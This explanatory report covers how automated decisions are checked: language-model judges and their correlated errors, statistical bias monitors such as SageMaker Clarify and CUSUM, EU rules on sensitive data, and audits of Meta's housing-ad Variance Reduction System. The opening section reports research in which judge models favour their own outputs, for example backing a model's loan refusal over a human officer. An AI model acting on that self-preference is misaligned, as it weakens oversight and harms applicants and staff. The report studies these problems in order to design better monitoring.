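Using the same model to make decisions and check them is the simplest arrangement and probably the worst. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines models that scored their own text higher than human readers thought it deserved. When further training made a model better or worse at recognising its own text, its preference for that text also changed, which suggests that recognition is part of the cause.

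A model with this preference would be poorly suited to judging between its own decision and a staff member's. If a loan officer overturns a model's refusal and the bank asks the same model which decision is better, it may favour the refusal even when the officer is right.

In hiring, self-preference can affect people directly, because applicants now use language models to write résumés that employers' models read. FeedBagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarises an experiment that found self-preference of between 67% and 82% in major models after controlling for résumé quality. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants. A second copy of the employer's model would probably repeat this bias instead of exposing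 it.

Labels can bias a language model towards writing attributed to humans, the opposite of self-preference. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and several language models compared pieces of writing, sometimes with false authorship labels. Both groups rated the same text higher when the label named a human author, and the effect was 2.5 times as strong in the models. A bank should therefore hide from the judge model whether a person or a model made a decision, although this won't remove self-preference if the judge can recognise its own style.

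### What an imperfect judge still catches

A judge can still greatly reduce errors for the cost of a second model and some staff time. With error rates of 5% and an r of 0.5, it would flag 476 of 10,000 decisions, and half of those would be real errors. A loan officer who opened 476 files at random would find about 24 errors. If officers corrected every error they saw among the flagged decisions, the share of wrong decisions would fall from 5% to about 2.6%.

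Knight and Leveson made a similar concession, writing that their result meant N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that nobody should use it. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Probably not*, summarises the likely benefit as additive but not multiplicative.

The judge's value also depends on what happens when it disagrees. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled flaps on the Airbus A310. If the programs' outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. A lender has no equivalent safe default, because refusing everyone on whom the models disagree would harm good applicants and approving them all would add losses. A person therefore has to read the disputed files.

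Reviewing every disagreement by hand can take a lot of work. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and those 681 included about 90% of the majority's errors.

The benefit disappears if the bank uses the judge as a reason to drop other checks. Supporters of N-version programming once argued that developers could test less because an output could be assumed correct whenever two versions agreed. A bank makes the same mistake if it stops spot-checking the decisions its judge approves, because those decisions contain all the shared errors. In the 5% example, a random sample of 500 approved decisions would contain about 14 errors if r were 0.5, and one or two if the models were independent. A loan officer could review the sample in a few days, and the results could show the bank which case it was in.

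### Which differences reduce shared errors

Using language models from different companies or changing their instructions has little effect on how often two models fail together. The table gives results for several such changes. The first two rows show how often models chose the same wrong answer, and the rest show the correlation of their errors.

| Change | Effect on shared errors | Source |
|---|---|---|
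| Different company | 2 points lower on Helm, 7 points lower on Hugging Face | Kim and colleagues |
| Different basic design | 8 points lower on Hugging Face | Kim and colleagues |
| Different model family | 0.39 instead of 0.44 | Kohli |
| Reworded instructions | 0.39, no real change | Kohli |
| More randomness in the answers | 0.39, no real change | Kohli |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 0.46 instead of 0.39 | Kohli |

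The last result is surprising because people often ask models to reason step by step to make them more careful. In Kohli's test, step-by-step reasoning also lowered the panel's accuracy, from 72.0% to 69.2%. The most similar pair in that test was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from rival companies, with a correlation of 0.60.

A less accurate judge may share fewer errors with the primary model, but the bank pays for the difference in false alarms. When two models have different error rates, e₁ and e₂, the formula becomes

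chance that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose a bank's primary model and the judge that checks it are each wrong 5% of the time, and their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.5. The bank then switches to a judge that is wrong 15% of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the primary model's. Over 10,000 decisions, the new judge would catch about 269 errors instead of 238, but it would also raise nearly 1,270 false alarms instead of 238.

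People differ from one another more than these models do. Kohli estimated that ten human readers provide between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test, while the nine models provide 2.2 to 2.5. A loan officer's opinion is therefore likely to add more than another model's, at least if the officer hasn't already seen the models' decisions.

The bank can also give the judge a different task or different evidence. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding a particular salary payment on a statement is easier than deciding whether someone can afford a loan, so a rubric of such narrow checks may avoid some of the shared errors. A payroll record that the primary model wasn't given could expose a misread statement even if both models tend to misread statements the same way. The tests by Kim, Goel and Kohli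 don't measure the benefit of extra evidence, because the models in each test answered the same questions from the same material.

Knight and Leveson suggested that software engineers learn from hardware designers, who look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make backup systems different. A bank could do this with the shared errors it finds in its random samples. If half of those errors involved applicants with irregular income from several jobs, the bank could send every such case to a loan officer, whether or not the two models agreed.

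## Bias monitors built into production software

Unlike a language-model judge, a bias monitor compares whole groups, so it needs enough people in each group to tell a pattern from chance. Companies can get such a monitor as part of the software that runs their models. For example, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers SageMaker, a platform for training and running models, which includes a bias-measuring tool called SageMaker Clarify.

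AWS stopped accepting new Clarify customers on July 30, 2026, according to its *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can keep using Clarify, and AWS advises everyone else to calculate the same measures in their own code. The cycle below is much the same with either approach.

### One monitoring cycle

Suppose a lender decides 2,000 applications a week from group A and 200 from group B. SageMaker logs the data on each application and the model's decision. The lender adds the applicant's group and, once it is known, the outcome label. Every decision needs an ID so that the lender can match it to an outcome that arrives a year later.

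Clarify next computes a measure for a window of time. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives the example of computing DPPL, another name for the selection-rate gap, every two days. A gap measured over two days depends partly on who happened to apply, so Clarify also calculates a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true gap. It draws many random samples from the window's decisions, recomputes the gap for each, and sets the width of the interval from how much the results vary.

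Finally, Clarify compares the interval with a range the lender chose as acceptable, such as 10 percentage points in either direction. It raises an alert only if the two don't overlap at all, in which case it also lists the group and the measure in a file, as AWS's *Bias Drift Violations* describes.

The interval prevents many false alarms. In each two-day window, the lender would decide about 570 applications from group A and 57 from group B. Even if it approved exactly half of each group in the long run, the measured gap would exceed 10 points in about 15% of windows, or about 27 times a year. With a 95% interval, Clarify would raise a false alarm about once every eight years.

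Customers who follow AWS's advice on replacing Model Monitor could lose this protection. Clarify's scheduled checks run through Model Monitor, a companion service that AWS has also closed to new customers. The replacement suggested in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* alerts customers when a gap crosses a threshold, and the page doesn't mention an interval. AWS supplies default thresholds for accuracy and for changes in the input data, but customers must set their own for fairness.

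A lack of alarms can also mean that the monitor has stopped working. If nobody from group B applies during a window, the monitor cannot compute a gap. AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis* states that errors and null values do not reach CloudWatch, the AWS service that displays the results and sends alarms. The lender therefore needs a separate alarm for missing results.

### How large a gap the monitor can notice

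Suppose the lender's true approval rates are 50% for group A and 45% for group B. Over a year, that 5-point gap means about 520 more refusals in group B than there would be at group A's rate. The standard error of one week's measured gap is

√(0.50 × 0.50/2,000 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

A test at the 5% level reports a gap only if the measured value is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 7.2 points. The true gap is 5 points, so the test detects it only in weeks when chance adds at least 2.2 points. This happens about 27% of the time, a probability called the power of the test.

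If the lender pools four weeks of decisions, the standard error halves and the power rises to about 77%. Four separate weekly tests would have a 72% chance of detecting the gap at least once, but a 19% chance of at least one false alarm on a fair system, compared with 5% for the pooled test.

The table shows how often different rules would raise an alarm with these groups. In the last row, group B's approval rate is 35%.

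| Alarm rule | True gap | One week | Four weeks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap differs significantly from zero | 5 points | 27% | 77% |
| Measured ratio is below 0.8 | 5 points | 8% | 0.3% |
| Whole interval is beyond 10 points | 5 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Whole interval is beyond 10 points | 15 points | 29% | 80% |

The true selection-rate ratio is 45 divided by 50, or 0.9, which stays above the 0.8 threshold however long the gap lasts. The measured ratio sometimes dips below 0.8 by chance, but more data makes that less likely. The third rule is designed not to raise an alert here, because the lender has declared gaps of up to 10 points acceptable. The last row is more worrying, because a gap 50% larger than the lender allows would go unreported in seven weeks out of ten.

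About nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the 200 applicants in group B, so more applicants from group A would barely reduce it. With 200 people in the smaller group, a weekly test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 10 points. For the same chance of detection, the gap would have to be about 31 points with 20 people, but only about 4 with 2,000. Ferrara argues that a fixed threshold therefore flags noise in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones, and proposes tests that adapt to group size.

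Pooling can also delay detection. If the gap opened only in the last of the four weeks, the pooled figure would be about 1.25 points, and the lender would probably notice the problem later than with weekly figures.

### A year of weekly tests

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on a fair system one time in twenty. If the lender runs it every week and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

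1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

The lender should expect two or three false alarms a year. If it checks five groups on two measures each, it should expect about 26, enough for staff to start ignoring them.

The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter, so that the chance of any false alarm in the whole year is about 5%. Each weekly test must then use a significance level of about 0.1%, and its power to detect the 5-point gap falls from 27% to under 3%. Over a full year of these tests, the lender would still have about a one-in-four chance of missing the gap, whereas a single test on the year's pooled data would almost certainly find it. The weekly tests do worse because each one ignores the data from earlier weeks.

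Repeating an ordinary test each week on all the data so far doesn't solve the problem either, because every test gives the lender another chance of a false alarm. Over 52 weeks, the probability of at least one false alarm is roughly a third.

### Adding up small excesses

Sequential methods make use of earlier results while allowing for repeated looks at the data. One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which carries each week's excess over into the next. In the version that Narla applied to fairness, the monitor keeps a running score:

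new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + measured gap − 0.11)

The 0.11 is the usual limit of 0.1 plus a slack of 0.01, which keeps trivial excesses from adding up. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes 0.1. The table shows seven invented weeks, with all values in percentage points, so the alarm threshold there is 10.

| Week | Measured gap | Gap minus 11 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
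| 1 | 8 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | −2 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 15 | 4 | 13 (alarm) |

Clarify's rule would not have triggered an alarm in any of these weeks. With groups of 2,000 and 200, the gap measured in a single week has to reach about 17 points before its whole confidence interval lies above 10 points.

CUSUM's advantage is greatest for gaps slightly above the limit. A steady gap of 12 points would set off the CUSUM alarm after about eight weeks on average, compared with about 13 weeks for Clarify's rule. At 15 points, both take about three weeks. CUSUM would still raise an unwanted alarm after about eight months on average if the true gap were exactly 10 points, which the lender has decided to tolerate.

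Narla tested the rule on 21 combinations of model and dataset, after correcting each model by setting a separate cut-off for each group. To simulate drift, Narla moved each model's gap 60% of the way back to where it had been before the correction. In one model that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, for example, the gap grew from 3 points to about 22.

Nine of the 21 triggered an alarm within two steps of going into use, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. An audit at launch could have missed this, since it would have recorded one income model as improved after its gap fell from 29 points to 19. Five more triggered an alarm seven or eight steps into the simulated drift, and the other seven never did. Narla fixed the size of each shift in advance, so these counts show how the rule behaves but don't measure how often real systems drift.

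Very small groups also distorted some of the early alarms, as they had distorted Narla's COMPAS figures. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, the corrected gap of one income model fell from 37 points to 8, below the limit, and that of another fell from 35 to 11, barely above it. A lender should set a minimum group size before it turns on a monitor, and review smaller groups by pooling more weeks of data.

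False alarms matter more if the lender responds to them by correcting the model. In Narla's tests, the correction worsened the disparity in three of the four cases where the original gap was below 5 points. The increases were small, ranging from 0.1 points (1.8 to 1.9) to 2.2 points (0.9 to 3.1), so all three models stayed well within the limit. But the lender would have made a working system slightly less fair. Where the original gap was above 20 points, the correction narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases, or 13 of 14 without the smallest groups.

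### Error bounds that hold all year

A CUSUM alarm doesn't measure the size of the gap or the uncertainty around it. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem in runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks a running system against a precise written specification. The paper's monitor updates its estimate of the gap, with a margin of error, after each decision.

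They distinguish two kinds of margin. A pointwise margin is correct with, say, 95% probability at any one moment chosen in advance. A uniform margin has a 95% probability of being correct at every moment, including all future ones, so the lender can look whenever it likes and act on what it finds. For one group's approval rate after t independent decisions, with an accepted chance of error δ, simplified versions of the two are

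pointwise margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

uniform margin = √(ln(π²t²/3δ) / 2t)

The researchers' own formulas include further terms for decisions that depend on earlier ones. The uniform margin divides the 5% chance of error among all the moments when someone might look. Later moments get smaller and smaller shares, so the total never exceeds 5%. The table gives both margins for group B's approval rate.

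| Decisions so far | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (one week) | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| 800 (four weeks) | 4.8 points | 10.5 points |
| 10,400 (one year) | 1.3 points | 3.3 points |

Henzinger and colleagues use a fair coin to prove that pointwise margins are not enough. At any given toss, the pointwise interval around the average so far has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value, but if the tosses continue forever, the interval is certain to miss it at some point. With a 5% chance of error, their argument applies only after more than 10¹⁷ tosses, so no lender will encounter the failure they describe. The ordinary 1.96-standard-error interval is narrower and fails much sooner, which is why weekly checks produce false alarms within a year.

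To monitor the gap with this guarantee, the lender has to combine the margins for both groups, and it would need about 42 weeks of data before a measured gap of 5 points clearly differed from zero. Henzinger and colleagues derive tighter bounds for systems in which the monitor can observe every relevant state, such as each applicant's credit score.

The method also assumes that the lender's decision rule stays the same. If the lender retrains its model in June, an average that starts in January mixes the old model with the new one. The lender could restart the average with each new model and also run CUSUM to detect changes between retrainings.

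*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes such checks easier to write. A user can set a limit on the selection-rate gap in one line, and the tool plots the gap as decisions arrive and marks each violation in red. The basic rule compares the measured gap with the limit without a margin of error, although users can have the tool pull estimates from small samples towards a preset value.

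The researchers tried FairMon on decisions that the Google Play Store made about reported content in December 2025, taken from an EU database. Software alone handled over 90% of cases in English and Italian throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest that there may be too few human moderators for some languages. The figures don't measure whether the decisions were right. Two-day windows would compare weekends with weekdays and could flag an ordinary weekly cycle as drift, which a window of whole weeks avoids.

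### When outcomes arrive late

Error-rate gaps depend on outcome labels, and AWS's replacement for Model Monitor can match late outcomes to earlier decisions by ID, but the matched records may still be incomplete. Suppose the lender approves 1,000 one-year loans in January, and 100 of them will eventually default. By June, perhaps 50 have defaulted and none have been fully repaid. A monitor that used only loans with a final outcome would find a default rate of 100%.

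The same problem can create a false gap between groups. If group B usually takes one-year loans and group A three-year loans, the lender will learn the final outcomes for group B much sooner. It should therefore compare loans of the same age on an event it can observe for all of them, such as a missed payment in the first three months.

A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the remaining figures can also be misleading. In the first section's example, 4.5% of the approved borrowers in group A would default, compared with 10.5% in group B. Someone relying on a monitor with only these figures might conclude that the lender was too lenient with group B, even though it was refusing good borrowers from that group more often than from group A. The lottery described for banks would supply some of the missing outcomes.

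### Missing and estimated group labels

Missing group labels distort the measured gap when the chance of having a label depends on both the group and the decision. If labels are missing at random, the lender only has less data and a wider interval. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, with approval rates of 50% and 45% as before. The lender has labels for 90% of applicants in group A, both approved and refused. In group B, it has labels for 90% of approved applicants but only 60% of refused ones, perhaps because some of those refused never completed a follow-up form.

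| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, group known | 450 | 405 |
| Refused, group known | 450 | 330 |
| Measured approval rate | 50% | 55% |

A real gap of 5 points against group B now appears as a gap of 5 points in its favour. A larger sample would only make the lender more confident of the wrong answer. Before trusting the gap, the lender should compare the share of approved applicants whose group is unknown with the same share of refused applicants. It can't make this comparison for each group separately, but a large overall difference suggests the measured gap may be wrong. Missing data on claimants also limits the checks on Britain's benefit-fraud model, which a later section covers.

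A lender that estimates race from surnames and addresses with BISG, as Meta also does to measure who sees housing advertisements, will mislabel some people. If these mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions within each group, the measured gap shrinks as follows:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of A labels that are wrong − share of B labels that are wrong)

If 2% of the A labels and 20% of the B labels are wrong, a true gap of 5 points appears as 3.9. The weekly test's power falls from 27% to about 18%, and the four-week test's from 77% to about 56%. If the lender knows these error rates, it can divide the measured gap by 0.78 to recover the true one. But the margin of error grows by the same factor, so the correction doesn't restore the lost power. The lender would need about 64% more data for that.

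Mistakes in estimating which group applicants belong to can make the approval gap look too large if those mistakes are related to the lender's decisions. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants in group B live in mostly group B areas, and the lender approves 42% of them. It approves 57% of the other 200, who live in richer, mixed areas, so group B's overall approval rate is 45%. If the lender's estimates label only the first 800 as B, the measured gap is about 8 points instead of 5. A lender can't tell whether its estimates shrink or exaggerate the gap without checking some of them against the groups applicants report for themselves.

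### What EU law allows lenders to measure

European law has begun to make real group labels easier to use. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as an organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer as one that uses it.

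The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. Its stated reason is that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, and from systems outside the high-risk category. One example in the regulation is tools that score applications for public permits, which may keep some groups from getting permits. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

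The new Article 4a sets strict conditions on this permission. An organisation may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary and when synthetic or anonymised data would not work, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The organisation must also limit reuse of the data, keep it secure and delete it once the bias has been corrected. While the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities wanted to allow such use only where the risk of harm from bias was serious enough, Mondaq reports.

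The deletion rule fits a one-off audit better than a monitor that runs every week. A lender could delete individual labels and keep only weekly totals for each group, which are enough to track approval rates and run CUSUM. To measure error rates, it would have to keep each applicant's label until the outcome was known, perhaps for more than a year, and be able to justify doing so. Even under the new article, a bank that has never recorded ethnic origin would still have to ask its applicants, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

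The same regulation postponed most of the AI Act's duties for credit scoring until December 2, 2027. *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), a report in the German trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin, explains how these duties depend on a bank's role. A bank that builds its own scoring system, or substantially changes one it bought, counts as a provider and is responsible for risk management, data quality, technical documentation and a formal compliance assessment. A bank that only uses a system is responsible for monitoring and human oversight. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

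Isaca, a professional association for IT auditors, is urging banks to test for bias now, because retraining a model, revising its data and changing internal procedures take months. A bank with a small minority group may also need several months of decisions to measure a moderate gap, so if it starts in the autumn of 2027, it will have little time left to correct one.

### How often anyone has tested a monitor

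Power calculations predict how a monitor should behave when its assumptions hold, but there is little evidence from live systems. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from elsewhere, such as vendors and practitioners. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

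The review covers every kind of monitoring, including checks for slow responses and faulty data, so there must be even less evidence on bias monitors alone. Companies may also run tests that they never publish. Naveed and colleagues found that software now does much of the work of observing systems and reporting problems, but people still do much of the configuring of monitors and the investigating of and responding to alarms. An evaluation that counted only correct alarms would not measure what people do.

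A lender can test a monitor's automatic alarms on a copy of its own records. It first shuffles the group labels at random, which removes any real difference between the groups, and counts how often the monitor raises an alarm. It then changes one in ten of group B's approvals to refusals, which lowers a 50% approval rate to 45%, and counts again. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the monitor's false-alarm rate and the rate at which it detects a 5-point gap. With 200 applicants a week from group B, an ordinary weekly test would miss the gap nearly three times out of four.

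## Meta's system for measuring and correcting who sees housing advertisements

Amazon's Clarify issues an alert and leaves the correction to staff, but the social media company Meta built a monitor that also makes the correction. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) measures who sees each US housing ad on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, compares that audience with the people who could have seen the ad, and changes the ad's bids to narrow the difference.

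The VRS came out of a legal case. In 2018 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Meta, then called Facebook, of breaking the Fair Housing Act through both targeting and delivery. Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad, and delivery is Meta's choice of which of those people actually see it. Meta restricted targeting in 2019 under a separate settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance. Those restrictions couldn't fix delivery, which can be skewed even when the target audience is neutral. If a landlord targets every adult in a city, Meta's software still predicts who is most likely to respond, and it may learn from past clicks to show the ad mostly to men.

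The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS) and to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Meta denied any wrongdoing. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the department's web page on the case.

### How Meta measures the gap

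An impression is one display of an ad to one user. An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta gives more weight to people who see more ads:

eligible ratio of a group = impressions of all ads seen by the group's eligible members / impressions of all ads seen by the whole eligible audience

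Suppose the eligible audience is 1,000 men who each saw 300 ads in the past month and 1,500 women who each saw 200. Each group accounts for 300,000 impressions, so each has an eligible ratio of 0.5, even though there are three women for every two men.

The delivery ratio is a group's share of the impressions of the ad itself. If men receive 400 of its first 1,000 impressions and women receive 600, the delivery ratios are 0.4 and 0.6. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of ratios:

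variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%

To match the eligible audience, a tenth of the impressions would have to go to men instead of women. This measure is not variance in the statistical sense. For race, the sum covers four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and everyone else.

Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues defend this baseline in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They argue that Meta's rules already limit discriminatory targeting and that the ranking software has no influence over who is eligible. The eligible audience also reflects what the advertiser wants, so the ads should stay reasonably relevant. But the baseline includes any skew that remains in the targeting. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly White town, the VRS will aim for a mostly White audience.

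### How the VRS changes who sees an ad

When a user is about to reach an advertising slot, Meta holds an auction among the ads that could fill it. Each ad's total bid is the advertiser's bid plus a quality bid that reflects the user's experience, and the highest total wins. The Variance Reduction System (VRS) can apply a multiplier to the advertiser's bid. Suppose a housing ad has an advertiser's bid of 8 and a quality bid of 4, and a rival ad has a total of 13. The housing ad would lose by 12 to 13, but a multiplier of 1.2 raises its total to 13.6, and it wins.

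To decide when to do this, Meta remeasures each ad's variance every time the ad gains a set number of impressions. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG, whose errors distort the result in the ways the previous section described. Meta then uses a technique called differential privacy, adding random noise to each group's count so that nobody can work out one person's race from a change in the totals.

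Meta adds fresh noise to every batch of impressions. After N batches, the total noise has grown by a factor of about √N and the count by a factor of N, so the relative error shrinks as 1/√N. If batches held 100 impressions and the noise in each count were typically about 10, the error would be about 10% of the total after one batch and 2% after 25. The VRS's measurements are therefore least accurate early in a campaign.

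A controller then chooses whether to raise the ad's bid for a particular user or leave it unchanged. In another version, it chooses between raising and lowering the bid. Its inputs are an embedding, which is a list of numbers summarising the user, and the direction of the ad's current imbalance. For gender, the second input indicates whether women are receiving too many or too few impressions, but not how large the gap is. Separate controllers handle gender and race, and a set of rules combines their choices.

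Meta trained the controllers on data from past auctions using reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward. The reward goes up by one for each impression that goes to an underserved group and down by one for each that goes to an overserved group. If women are underserved and receive 70 of the next 100 impressions, the reward is 70 − 30 = 40.

The controller never receives a user's race or gender. But raising bids for some users can only shift the audience towards women if the embeddings of women and men tend to differ, and the same is true of race. The monitor at Upstart searched for proxies for race because lenders may not use them, whereas Meta's correction depends on such proxies. Meta's design keeps recorded race and gender out of the auction, but information correlated with them still affects the bids.

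### The targets and the published results

The settlement left the targets for later negotiation. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the agreed targets in a letter to the court in January 2023. They apply to coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is within a given limit, and they rose in three stages during 2023. The table compares the first and final targets with the results for May to August 2024 in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the firm that reviewed Meta's figures.

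| Ads and measure | Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 impressions, gender | 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, gender | 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, estimated race | 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, estimated race | 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
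| At least 300 impressions, gender | 10% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions, gender | 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions, estimated race | 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions, estimated race | 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met all eight final targets. It had also passed the first review, as Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced. Guidehouse verified Meta's compliance for September to December 2023 and January to April 2024.

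These figures don't show how much of the result the VRS produced, because they don't include the coverage Meta would have had without it. Timmaraju and colleagues do report a significant improvement in a controlled comparison on Meta's own platforms. In an outside test, described below, most ads were within the tighter gender limit even with the VRS off.

### What the outside reviewer could check

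Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, a consulting firm, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months, Meta sent the firm a file covering each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. The file gave the totals for each group in the eligible and actual audiences, along with the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recomputed the variance and coverage, and its results differed from Meta's by 0.0 percentage points on all eight measures.

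Two parties that apply the same formula to the same totals should get exactly the same result. A match rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic, but the totals could still be wrong.

To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse built an artificial dataset representing ten days of housing ads. It found that Meta's method of sampling the eligible audience was consistent with random selection. Coverage was sensitive to the probability cut-off Meta uses to assign people to racial groups, but Guidehouse accepted the 50% cut-off because it is common practice. It also concluded that the privacy noise was unlikely to make Meta's results look better than they were. More ads were just inside each limit than just outside it, so random noise should move more ads out of the limits than into them.

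The sample sizes are more worrying. Meta aims to measure each ad's eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users, which would give a simple percentage a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points. Some samples were smaller, and Guidehouse examined the effect only where at least one daily sample had 385 users or fewer. With 385 users, the margin of error is 5 points, which equals the stricter variance limit. Guidehouse calculated that Meta would still have met its targets even if the effect on coverage had been as large as possible.

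The most detailed outside criticism of this arrangement is *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, by Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025). They point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads, had no privileged access to Meta's internal data and received no information about costs. They also write that Meta did not give Guidehouse the settings for the noise it adds for privacy, although Guidehouse's report states that the compliance agreement defines them. Meta's public documents omit these settings, so outsiders still can't tell whether a discrepancy comes from noise or from biased delivery.

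Under the settlement, Guidehouse could request any information it needed to verify the targets, and a court could settle disputes over access. If Meta missed its targets in two consecutive periods, either side could start a process that might end with a judge imposing a remedy. Relman Colfax had no such court backing when Upstart rejected its rule on accuracy. But Relman Colfax could investigate the whole model and propose a better one, while Guidehouse's job was to confirm eight percentages, none of which measured cost or the number of people who saw an ad.

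### Running the same ad with and without the VRS

Imana and colleagues, from Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the VRS with tools available to any advertiser. They ran pairs of identical ads and labelled only one ad in each pair as housing, which should turn the VRS on. None of the ads was really for housing, because leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. The six ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

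The researchers uploaded lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Meta doesn't report the race of people who see an ad, but it reports their region. For the race tests, the researchers took Black voters from some regions and White voters from others, so they could tell each viewer's race from the region. Every ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Six ads, two characteristics and three sets of voters made 36 pairs.

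In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5%. For gender, 15 of 18 ads had a variance below 5% even without the VRS, leaving little to correct.

This calculation is partly circular. The researchers didn't know Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average results of the VRS ads, which makes those ads look close to the baseline almost by definition. A separate check supports the estimate. Of the people on the lists whom Meta could match to accounts, about 43% were Black and 57% were White, almost the same as the 42% and 58% the researchers had used.

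On average, ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people than ads without it, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the VRS changes their bids or how much that costs them.

Six pairs used the hair-product ad, which Meta's system tended to show to Black users and women when the VRS was off. In four of them, both groups being compared saw less of the ad with the VRS on. In a fifth, far fewer people in one group saw the ad, without a corresponding increase in the other.

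The test was small, and the two ads in a pair went to different voters, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. The housing label might also affect delivery in ways unrelated to the VRS. A landlord with a larger budget could see a different increase in cost. Still, the race results were consistent enough that the fall in variance was probably not due to chance.

Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets, so the researchers ran the hair-product ad again with job and credit labels. The table shows the share of impressions that went to Black users.

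| Label on the hair-product ad | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance stayed above 10% with the employment and credit labels. The test used one ad and three sets of voters, but it suggests the correction was much weaker where nobody outside Meta was checking it.

### How Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone

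Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The terms count impressions instead of people, so Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each group would have 100 impressions, and the variance would be zero if both eligible ratios were 0.5. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

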